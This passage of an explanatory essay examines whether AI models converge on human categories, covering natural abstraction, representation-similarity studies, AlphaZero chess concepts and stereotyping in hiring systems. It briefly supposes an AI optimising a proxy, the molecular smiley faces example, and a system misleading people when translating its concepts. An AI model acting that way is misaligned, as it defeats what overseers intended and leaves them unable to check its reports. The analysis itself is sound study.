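4. The summaries are separate options with gaps between them, not points on a continuous range.

The standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and describing the position and velocity of each one takes six numbers. But the molecules collide billions of times a second, which quickly scrambles any information about where a particular one started. For most purposes, only a few numbers still matter after that: the amount of gas (n), its volume (V) and its temperature (T). These also determine its pressure (P), through the ideal gas law:

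PV = nRT, where R is a constant.

If someone warms a bottle of air sealed with a cork from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius, the pressure inside rises by about 7 per cent. Anyone, human or not, who wants to know whether the cork will pop out needs these few numbers.

The gas is good evidence for the first claim, at least for systems like it, but weaker evidence for the others. People lived with warm and cold air for thousands of years before Joseph Black clearly separated temperature from heat in the eighteenth century, so even a very useful abstraction can take a long time to find. The right summary also depends somewhat on the question. An observer predicting where smoke will drift across a room needs to know about air currents as well as temperature.

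### Different senses, limits and goals

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two minds share abstractions, it is almost always because the minds are alike. It goes through several ways in which minds could differ.

Two agents might form different categories because they have different senses. If one machine sees through a colour camera and another through a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form the category "blue". The agents might also live in different surroundings, like a programmer and someone on a remote island who has never come across a laptop. Or they might have different limits or goals, which the essay illustrates with a simple game.

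In a game played on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white, the player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the square it is on. One player scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. If this player has plenty of memory, it can store a separate instruction for every square and never group them. If its program has to be short, it will probably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same senses, grid and need for a short program, but scores points for white squares around the edge and black squares in the middle. It will probably form the categories "edge" and "middle" instead.

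The essay suggests several ways to defend the hypothesis against such cases. One is to restrict it to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but this brings it close to the trivial claim that identical minds will use identical abstractions. Another is to claim only that the world has an objective set of good abstractions, not that most minds will arrive at them.

In a reply below the essay, Wentworth agrees that the surroundings have to be mostly the same, but not the senses, goals or limits. He says different senses only mean that minds need more ability before they converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they developed both concepts as their abilities grew. Different goals and limits shouldn't prevent convergence either, provided they reward fairly general abilities and the minds acquire them. If such minds failed to converge, he says,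 that would count against the hypothesis.

Wentworth also accepts that a mind could do without natural abstractions. It could reason about particles, which would be accurate but could take exponentially more computing power, or it could use a poor abstraction, which would need little computing power but give wrong answers. He argues that a mind has to use natural abstractions to reason both correctly and efficiently.

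This answers the objection from the grid game, because changing the colours of 36 squares requires no general ability. But it makes the hypothesis hard to test, since its defenders can say that any machine that fails to converge isn't capable enough yet. It also implies little about specialised machines, which may need only a few natural abstractions. A system that only estimates attendance might never form the category "tree".

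Another participant added that goals can spread categories from one mind to another. If both players used the same grid, the first would have to learn "edge" and "middle" to predict the second player's moves. Similarly, a machine that works among people has to know the categories they act on, even if it would not have formed them itself.

### Whether AI models converge

Researchers can test part of the hypothesis by checking whether different AI models represent the world in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known version of this idea, proposes that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with pictures and text as the shadows.

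The researchers first compared 78 vision models. The models that did well on more tasks tended to represent pictures in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied more. But Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) points out that models trained on the same data may only be getting better at learning that data's quirks. Convergence is more convincing when the models were trained on different types of data.

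Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the picture's caption. The score is the share of pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second, averaged over all 1,024 pictures. For example, if two of the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, the lighthouse picture scores 0.2.

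Better language models tended to agree more with vision models. But the highest agreement score was only about 0.16, on a scale where chance gives about 0.01 and perfect agreement gives 1. The researchers left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different AI models might come to represent the world in similar ways. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one, so a model that has to do many tasks has fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. If this is right, more capacity would make models' categories more like each other's, though not necessarily more like people's.

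The researchers also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a model learns to judge whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The best such model represents them with a similarity of

log [P(a,b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. Here P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and P(a,b) is how often they occur together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that snow is present 4 per cent of the time, a sledge 1 per cent, and both together 0.8 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would occur together only 0.04 per cent of the time. The ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3. In the idealised world, every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, so the frequencies are the same in both. A model that sees only pictures and a model that reads only text will then arrive at the same similarities.

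Real pictures and sentences don't match up this neatly. The sentence "a dog in the snow" fits countless pictures, and no picture expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that image and language models can converge only on information that pictures and text both contain. They also note that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could lead models to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

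### What the similarity scores measure

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later identified a problem with some of the evidence. Several measures of similarity rise as models get bigger, even if the models have nothing in common. One reason is that bigger models describe each item with more numbers, which increases chance similarity when there are only about a thousand items. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Bigger models have more layers, so they are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

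To correct for this, the EPFL researchers shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and measured the similarity again. They did this many times to find a threshold, τ, that chance alone would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(original score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. Suppose a large model scores 0.50 and its threshold is 0.40, while a small model scores 0.30 and its threshold is 0.16. The large model looks much more similar to the vision model at first, but both have a corrected score of about 0.17.

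The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's ability.

| What the measure compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| All similarities between items at once (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| The overall shape of the two sets of points (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
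| Which items are nearest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable models therefore still matched each other better on which things are close together, but there was much less evidence that their overall arrangements were becoming more alike. Similarly, two maps could show the same neighbours for every village but different distances between them. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Maria Brbić says that what matters is "who is near whom". The researchers call this idea the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and say it refines the original idea rather than refuting it.

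*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is fairly coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest match to a car may just be another car. Among millions, a vision model's nearest match may be a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model's is a caption about the same make. When the researchers increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap between the ten nearest pictures and the ten nearest captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked with the same type of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between pictures and text stayed stable when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten.

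More detailed descriptions only partly closed the gap between language and vision models. The researchers gave language models captions of up to 500 words, but agreement with vision models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Both kinds of model seem to group cars with other cars, but they organise the cars within that group differently.

Two later studies are more favourable to convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the EPFL correction can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, it changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85, and the researchers could predict the drop from features of the individual models. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question.

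Koepke and colleagues reported that agreement with vision models levels off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that more capable language models, including newer ones, did agree more with vision models when people had written careful descriptions of the pictures. The correlation between this agreement and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.66 with these descriptions and 0.46 with Wikipedia's captions. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. The overlap in neighbours between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models that worked with the same type of data.

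There is good evidence that different models agree on broad groupings, and that more capable models agree more, in at least some conditions. The evidence that they draw the same fine distinctions is much weaker. Together, these findings suggest that the category "car" is easy to find in both pictures and text, but not that every capable model will agree on whether a pickup truck is a car.

### Convergence under shared conditions

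Convergence also doesn't show whether the shared categories come from the world or from similarities between the models. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, proposes a weaker alternative to natural abstraction. It compares categories to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which had very different ancestors but look alike because both need to swim fast. But squid also hunt in the sea and look nothing like sharks, so a shark's shape depends on having a spine as well as on the physics of water.

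On this view, different minds form similar categories when they learn from similar data under similar pressures. One pressure on nearly every mind is that storing and processing information uses resources, so short descriptions are useful. Describing every atom in an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful is enough to predict where it will land. According to the essay, almost any mind in our universe should therefore find arithmetic and approximate objects. Minds that act at about our size would probably also have categories like liquids, containers and tools. Aliens would probably learn the categories "money" and "promise" only if they studied life on Earth.

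An image classifier may agree with people about thousands of ordinary photographs of apples, yet call an apple a toaster after someone alters the photograph so slightly that a person would barely notice. Stanislav Fort and a colleague trained classifiers to give consistent answers when they saw the same picture at several resolutions. After that, anyone who wanted to fool the classifiers had to make changes that people could understand. For example, a picture altered to change the answer from "elephant" to "dinosaur" showed a green elephant with spikes. The photographs alone had not produced human-like categories, so the classifier's design mattered too.

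*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models that learn to predict how an environment changes. Models of the same environment developed similar representations, but only within limits that depended on the models' design.

One reader of the essay objected that the pressures that matter may be nearly universal, because all capable minds need to predict well and use their resources efficiently. If so, the two hypotheses make similar predictions about very capable machines, but they still differ about machines with unusual designs or narrow tasks. Current evidence can't settle which hypothesis is right, because most of the models researchers have compared are neural networks with similar training.

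### Data that people collected

A further objection is that these models don't learn from the world directly. People photographed things they found interesting, usually with cameras designed for the light that human eyes can see, and wrote captions in their own categories. Vision and language models might agree about cars partly because people photograph and write about cars. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also chose what those instruments measure, often based on existing theories.

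*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related objection to treating similar representations as evidence for a single underlying reality. Some of the similarity may be spurious correlation, and even real agreement might extend only to local structure useful for particular tasks.

The objection is strong against the claim that models have found the one correct way to divide up the world, but weaker against the claim that some of their categories mark real structure. People's choices affect which patterns end up in the data, but people didn't invent all of those patterns. For example, round red fruits often have stalks, whether or not a photographer chooses to take pictures of apples. Instruments can also detect things that nobody was looking for. In 1964, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found an unexplained hiss in a radio antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from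 the early universe.

Models of atoms and molecules give somewhat better evidence, because they aren't trained on everyday photographs and descriptions. According to Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, researchers compared seven models that predict how atoms interact. The models differed in design and training data, but they organised atoms and their surroundings in very similar ways and preserved trends from the periodic table. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture of matter* describes another study, in which models that did better at their training task had representations closer to the best model's.

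Human theories still influence these models, since physicists usually produce the training data with calculations based on quantum mechanics. But quantum mechanics predicts the results of experiments extremely accurately, so the patterns in those calculations are probably not mainly a product of human taste.

### Which human categories this could support

Temperature is one of the best candidates for a category that the world itself favours. It is useful for many purposes, and a hot stove would burn even someone who had no concept of heat. Trees are also a good candidate, because something with a trunk very probably has roots, wood and leaves too, whether or not anyone calls it a tree.

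But even the category "tree" depends partly on what the observer wants to know. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. A machine that predicts shade or timber has good reason to group oaks with pines, while one that analyses plant genes might group oaks with strawberries. Both groupings are real patterns in Dennett's sense.

Other categories exist because people use them. A banknote is money only because people accept it as payment. Money is still real, and a machine that ignored it would predict human behaviour very badly. But money is a pattern that people maintain, and another society could maintain a different one.

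The category "under twenty-five" combines a physical fact, the time since someone's birth, with a convention, the line drawn at twenty-five. In the discussion of *Abstractions are not Natural*, one participant made a similar distinction, observing that distance may be a natural abstraction but the metre is not, because other cultures have measured distance in cubits or yards. The convention can still have real effects. Because many car-hire firms charge drivers under twenty-five extra, a machine that predicted car hire would find a real change at that age.

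Workers do differ in age, but a stereotype about young workers holds only if age also correlates with the presumed trait, and people may have created that correlation themselves. Suppose warehouse workers of all ages turn up for 95 per cent of day shifts and 85 per cent of late shifts, which end after the last bus. Managers assign young staff to late shifts four times out of five, and older staff one time out of five. Young staff will then attend 87 per cent of their shifts, and older staff 93 per cent. This six-point gap is real, and a machine could discover it without reading any prejudiced text, but it comes entirely from the rota. If half of each group's shifts were late ones, both groups would attend 90 per cent.

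Convergence would not protect a machine from this mistake, because several capable models could all find the same link between age and attendance in the firm's records. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but still to reflect them. An accurate model of these records would predict next month's attendance well if the rota stayed the same, but would be wrong about young workers as soon as the rota changed.

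Some generalisations about groups of people don't come from how others treat them. Eyesight tends to get worse with age in any society, and a medical system that ignored age would make avoidable mistakes. But each generalisation needs its own evidence, and a correlation in a firm's records isn't enough. The warehouse could check by assigning shifts at random for six months. If the gap between young and older staff disappeared, the rota had probably caused it.

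## Could advanced AI use categories that people lack?

A machine could group things coarsely in ways that no person does. For example, a hiring system might ignore age entirely and still sort ten thousand applicants into thirty types that no manager has ever thought of. This possibility can be easy to overlook when considering only the inheritance argument, that a machine will use human categories, and the abundance argument, that it will do without coarse ones.

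### Smiling faces

People might not notice that an AI was using a category they lack, because it could match a human one on every case they had checked. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed making machines care about people by first training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligent machine built this way might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that such a machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

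Yudkowsky answers this question with an example in *Magical Categories*. A learner sees eleven labelled photographs, three of smiles and eight of frowns, cats, a boat and a car. Later it encounters a fourth human smile and two molecular smiley faces. Two categories fit all eleven labels perfectly, but one includes only the human smile of the three new cases, and the other includes all three. Which category the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, but which one is right depends on what people want.

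A machine with the second category could easily tell a face from a molecule, but it would count both as smiles. People also count different things as smiles for different purposes. Someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is a painting. Hibbard excludes molecular faces because he doesn't want a machine to make them, but he would never need that reason to label ordinary photographs, so the labels don't reflect it.

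The same could happen to "attendance" in a hiring system. Suppose the system learns who attended from door-card records. For years, everyone who clocked in with a card was there, so "attended" and "clocked in" match on all 200,000 recorded shifts. Then the firm lets staff clock in by phone, and some do so without coming to work. A system that had learned "clocked in" would count them as present, and no test on the old records could have revealed the problem.

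Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a network trained to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers train it on fifty photographs with tanks and fifty without. It then classifies another hundred photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The second hundred photographs came from the same batch as the first, so they couldn't expose the mistake.

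Sometimes people have not yet decided where a category's boundary lies, and a machine can't match a human category at a point where people disagree about it. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine how to classify her, because nobody then had to consider such a case.

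The learner in the smile example has very little information. A language model is also trained on what people write about smiles, and could probably predict that Hibbard would reject a molecular one. This partly supports Hibbard, but it shows only that the model has learned the human category, while his plan requires the machine to rely on it. If engineers reward a machine whenever a separate classifier detects a smile, the classifier's category determines the reward, whatever else the machine has learned.

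### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

Models' categories might become more like ours as the models improve, at least for a while. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, attributes this view to Olah, who then led an OpenAI team that studied the insides of neural networks. In this account, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use muddled versions. Still better models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was that people could understand InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, better than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until models reached about human level. After that, he expected their concepts to remain clear-cut but become "quite alien".

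Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation, but Olah called it "pretty accurate" in a comment on the post. When asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people, Olah speculated that it had concepts human players lacked. He hoped that people could understand them with enough effort. He expected concepts beyond human level to be very useful to anyone who mastered them, but increasingly hard to master.

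Another researcher, Daniel Filan, thought the evidence for the first part of this curve was weak. It came mainly from image classifiers, and researchers did not know how those networks built their apparent concepts. Filan also pointed out that a system can use simple concepts that are hard to find from outside. For example, a person finds the concept of a chair easy, but neuroscientists can't easily read it from the brain's wiring.

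Evidence since then is mixed. Cammarata found neurons easier to interpret than many researchers had expected, and Hong and colleagues found that larger models' word ratings were closer to people's. But Shani and colleagues found that model size made little difference in their tests of everyday objects. None of these results shows what happens to concepts once AI systems surpass human level.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) argues that the answer depends on the kind of concept. A machine that already recognises dogs is unlikely to find stranger and better ways of doing so as it improves, since the features people use may be the best ones. Unfamiliar concepts are much more likely in physics and mathematics, where people keep replacing their own concepts. Modern physicists describe matter very differently from how the ancient Greeks did, but people's idea of a dog has changed little.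 New activities also create new categories. Nobody needs the category "pawn" before playing chess, and a machine may need new categories for tasks that people have never attempted.

The essay also argues that machines have a reason to keep some familiar concepts, because better ones can take more computation to use. Classical mechanics predicts the path of a cannonball with far less computation than quantum mechanics. The extra computation matters less as machines become more powerful, and some new concepts make hard problems easier.

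The point about dogs is convincing if the task is to predict what people will call a dog, but a machine with a different task might group animals differently, as with the oaks and strawberries.

### What Wentworth and Yudkowsky expect

Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, thought it explained most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 statement that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth argues that if this were true in the extreme, nobody could reliably instruct such an AI, because it could not represent what the words meant. In a milder version, the AI could represent human concepts, but only through very long descriptions that would be hard to get exactly right. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

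Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more moderate position. He would not be surprised to find separate thoughts about electrons inside an AI, and he expected some match with human concepts wherever the task was only to predict the natural world. He expected less of a match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for concepts that depend partly on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand". A machine that never experienced effort might lack that concept and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method worked on them. He added that "easy to understand" might still be general enough to have some counterpart in such a machine.

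Martin Randall, another participant, pointed out how different this was from the 2022 statement and questioned whether the line between the two kinds of concept was clear. Someone had offered "marriage" as a concept that does not depend on the thinker. Randall replied that after a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while Randall would say they had. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how large a difference had to be before it mattered, since people also differ from one another.

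Other participants argued that a machine could learn human concepts without thinking like a human. Ebenezer Dukakis suggested that a person could learn to predict what an alien species found easy to understand without sharing its way of thinking. Wentworth later took a similar view. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still have the concept and use it to predict people.

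Wentworth and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than the 2022 statement suggests. Both allow that a machine could learn a human concept without using it in its own thinking. In hiring, anyone can observe whether a worker "turned up on Tuesday", and a machine would probably record it much as a manager does. But "easy to manage" depends on the manager's patience and habits. A machine could learn to predict which applicants a manager would describe that way, but it would have no other reason to group them.

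### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess provides evidence about whether AI can have concepts that people lack. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays much better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Any concept behind such a difference was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that it had considered. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at a given step of the chosen line, and z⁻ the same for a worse line. They looked for a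 list of weights, v, that solved

minimise the sum of the absolute values in v, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Under the constraint, the chosen line always scores at least as high on the concept as the worse line. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising the weights sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

This produced many candidates, some of which described only a single position. To remove those, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet play in line with it. They trained it on example positions and tested it on new ones. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept only the concepts they could express better using the network's activity on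 AlphaZero's positions than its activity on the human ones. That removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

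| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 33 per cent | 58 per cent |
| 3 | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 4 | 38 per cent | 44 per cent |

The percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 afterwards. All four players improved, but the test was small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. It also had no comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style more than any particular concept. The researchers did include a comparison when they taught the student network, and examples of the concept helped it much more than random positions did.

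The concepts were unusual combinations of familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. Chess players know this trick, but here the pawn's new position also lets AlphaZero give up its queen several moves later for less valuable pieces and a lasting advantage. The grandmaster given this puzzle had moved the bishop straight to the final square, and called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the reason for it. This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four new ones after studying it. Another concept, about gaining space instead of winning back lost material, was harder. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later one.

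Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which ideas they consider relevant. Chess teachers tell beginners to control the centre, bring out their pieces and protect the king. These rules help people with limited time, but they discourage some good moves. AlphaZero follows them less closely and puts less weight on the value of the pieces. This fits the abundance argument quite well, since AlphaZero can search further than people can. But AlphaZero still uses general concepts, and an earlier study found many human chess concepts in its network, so even a system far above human level can contain familiar concepts alongside new ones.

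The results support Olah's hope that people can learn some concepts beyond human level. They don't show that people could learn most of them, because the researchers kept only the teachable ones. Many of the rejected candidates were probably useless. Others may have been real concepts that were too complicated for the student, but the results don't show how many.

### Where numbers gain a digit

A model can also have an internal boundary that it can't describe. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) tested six models with 4 to 9 billion weights. In psychology, categorical perception means that people can more easily tell two similar sounds apart when the sounds fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two categories, such as "b" and "p".

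Cacioli gave the models sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and measured how far apart the models' representations of the numbers were. One formula for the distance between numbers x and y uses only their sizes:

|log x − log y|.

A second formula adds 1 to the distance if one number is below ten and the other is not. With natural logarithms, the first formula puts 9 and 10 slightly closer together than 8 and 9 (0.105 compared with 0.118). The second increases the distance from 9 to 10 to 1.105. The second formula fitted slightly better in every layer of main interest in all six models. The improvement was 4 to 13 times as large at one hundred, where numbers gain a third digit. There was no such boundary at 15 and only a trace of one at 150.

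The models showed no boundary between hot and cold temperatures, although people have common words for that distinction. So in this test, the way people write numbers affected the models' representations, but the familiar categories of hot and cold did not. Cacioli also gave the models made-up words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", and told them the order of the words. The boundary was much weaker with these words, so the written form of real numbers seems to be the main cause of the stronger boundary.

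Only two of the six models, Gemma and Qwen, could sort the numbers by how many digits they had, and Qwen put the boundary one or two numbers too high. The other four failed, though one of them had not been trained to answer questions, so its failure is weak evidence. Yet five of the models, including some that failed, were more confident about which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary.

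In one model, Cacioli shifted the internal activity in the direction that separated one-digit from two-digit numbers. Shifting it in an early layer changed the model's confidence considerably, but shifting it in the middle layers, where the boundary was clear, had almost no effect. Researchers who find a category in one of a model's layers therefore can't assume that the model relies on it there.

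People share this category, since they understand the difference between one digit and two, and psychologists have found that human reaction times also jump at multiples of ten. But the example shows that the form of the input can create a category in a model, and that asking the model may not reveal it. A hiring system with a similar boundary might treat the difference between nine and ten missed shifts as larger than the difference between eight and nine, and be unable to explain why.

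### Colour words that drift

Even a machine that starts with human categories can come to use different ones. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained neural networks on colour names that English speakers had used in a game. The networks then played the game with each other. One network saw three colours and named one of them with a single word, and the other had to pick that colour.

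The researchers measured how compact the categories were. If people call two shades green, they usually call the shades in between green too. For each word, the researchers took the smallest region without dents or holes that enclosed all its colours, and calculated what share of that region the word covered. A score of 1 means that the word covered the whole region. They also measured how far the centre of each word's colours had moved from the human one, on a scale where people can just see a difference of two or three.

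| Training | Words used | Compactness | Distance from human meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 14 | 0.60 | 10 |
| Then games with one listener | 32 | 0.24 | 40 |
| Then games with thirty listeners | 22 | 0.31 | 49 |
| Thirty listeners, with rare words repeated in the human examples | 30 | 0.37 | 38 |
| People | 49 | 0.32 | – |

After the games, pairs with one listener chose correctly 94 per cent of the time, up from 87 per cent. But their colour categories became more scattered than human ones, and the meanings of the words changed a lot. A word only had to distinguish one colour from two others, so "green" could also cover some distant shade without causing many mistakes. The categories were highly compact before the games partly because the vocabulary was small, and a few broad categories are less likely to be scattered.

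With more listeners, the speaker was less able to rely on private understandings with one partner, and its categories became more compact but moved further from human meanings. This is evidence against expecting communication alone to keep a machine's words close to ours. However, these networks communicated only with other networks. If the speaker had called a pink chip "green" to a human listener, the listener would presumably have chosen the wrong chip, giving the speaker a reason to change.

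### Groups without a name

Machines can also sort people into groups that nobody recognises. In 2022 the legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that this creates unfairness that discrimination law mostly does not cover. Some of these groups have ordinary names, such as dog owners or video gamers. Others are made up of people who share a pattern in their clicks or web traffic, and may have no description that a person would understand.

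Suppose a hiring system finds that applicants who complete the form after midnight, on an old phone, and pause for a long time at the question about references have an expected attendance of 80 per cent. It marks down everyone who fits the pattern. No manager has thought of these people as a group, and they don't think of themselves as one. The system's presumption about them is still a stereotype, but one it could not have inherited from people.

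Changing "under twenty-five" to "over forty" on the file would not reveal this stereotype, because the estimate doesn't depend on age. The firm would have to guess that phones and pauses mattered before it could test them. An applicant would find the stereotype even harder to detect. People who suspect that a firm rejects them for their age can compare notes with others of the same age, and in many countries they can go to court, but someone in an unnamed group doesn't know who else is in it.

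Discrimination law usually protects a list of characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, partly because people can't easily change them. Wachter argues that groups created by algorithms can be just as hard to leave, since people can't change a behaviour if they don't know it counts against them. These groups may also be unstable, because a system that rewards short pauses this month might reward long ones next month.

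Grouping people by something unfamiliar, such as a pattern of clicks, may do less harm than using familiar groups if only one firm does it, but not if many firms use the same hiring system. Unfamiliar groups can also overlap with familiar ones. If most people who apply after midnight are young, a system that rejects those applicants will reject many young people without using their age.

### Translating into human words

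An AI system that works with people has to describe its conclusions in words they understand, even if its own categories are strange to them. But it can describe a conclusion in human categories without having relied on them to reach it, and the description may leave out or distort what matters.

Suppose the midnight pattern covers 100 applicants, of whom 60 are under twenty-five. Another 340 young applicants don't fit the pattern and have an expected attendance of 94 per cent. If the system describes the people it has rated lower as "young", a manager who knows the average for all 400 young applicants will expect attendance of about 92 per cent. That is far too high for the 60 who fit the pattern and slightly too low for the other 340. The word also doesn't describe the 40 older applicants who fit the pattern. Worse, the manager may add assumptions about young workers that the system never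 used.

A longer description could be more accurate. The system could list the time, the phone and the pause, and the manager could ask whether any of these had anything to do with attendance. But a pattern might involve hundreds of details, and a complete list would be no easier to understand than the original data. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* compares the difficulty to that of a modern physicist trying to explain a bag of electronics to people in the year 500. The essay also warns that a system could mislead people when it translates its concepts into human terms, because they can't easily check the translation.

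People can learn new concepts instead of translating everything into old ones. The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues chose puzzles partly to avoid inventing words for AlphaZero's ideas. This worked with some of the world's best players, who spent a long time on each position. A manager reading two hundred applications has less time and expertise, and a rejected applicant who wants to know why may see only one example.

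An AI can also mistranslate human concepts into its own categories. If a firm tells its system to judge applicants "fairly", the system has to connect that word to its own categories. Its version of fairness might match the firm's on every application anyone has discussed but differ on the next one, as in the molecular smiles example.

A firm could measure how much the system's explanations leave out by showing managers the explanations for some applicants and asking them to predict the system's estimates for others. The test should include unusual applicants, because an explanation that works for typical cases may fail near the edges of a category. If the managers predict 90 per cent for an applicant and the system's estimate is 70, the explanation has missed something the system relies on.
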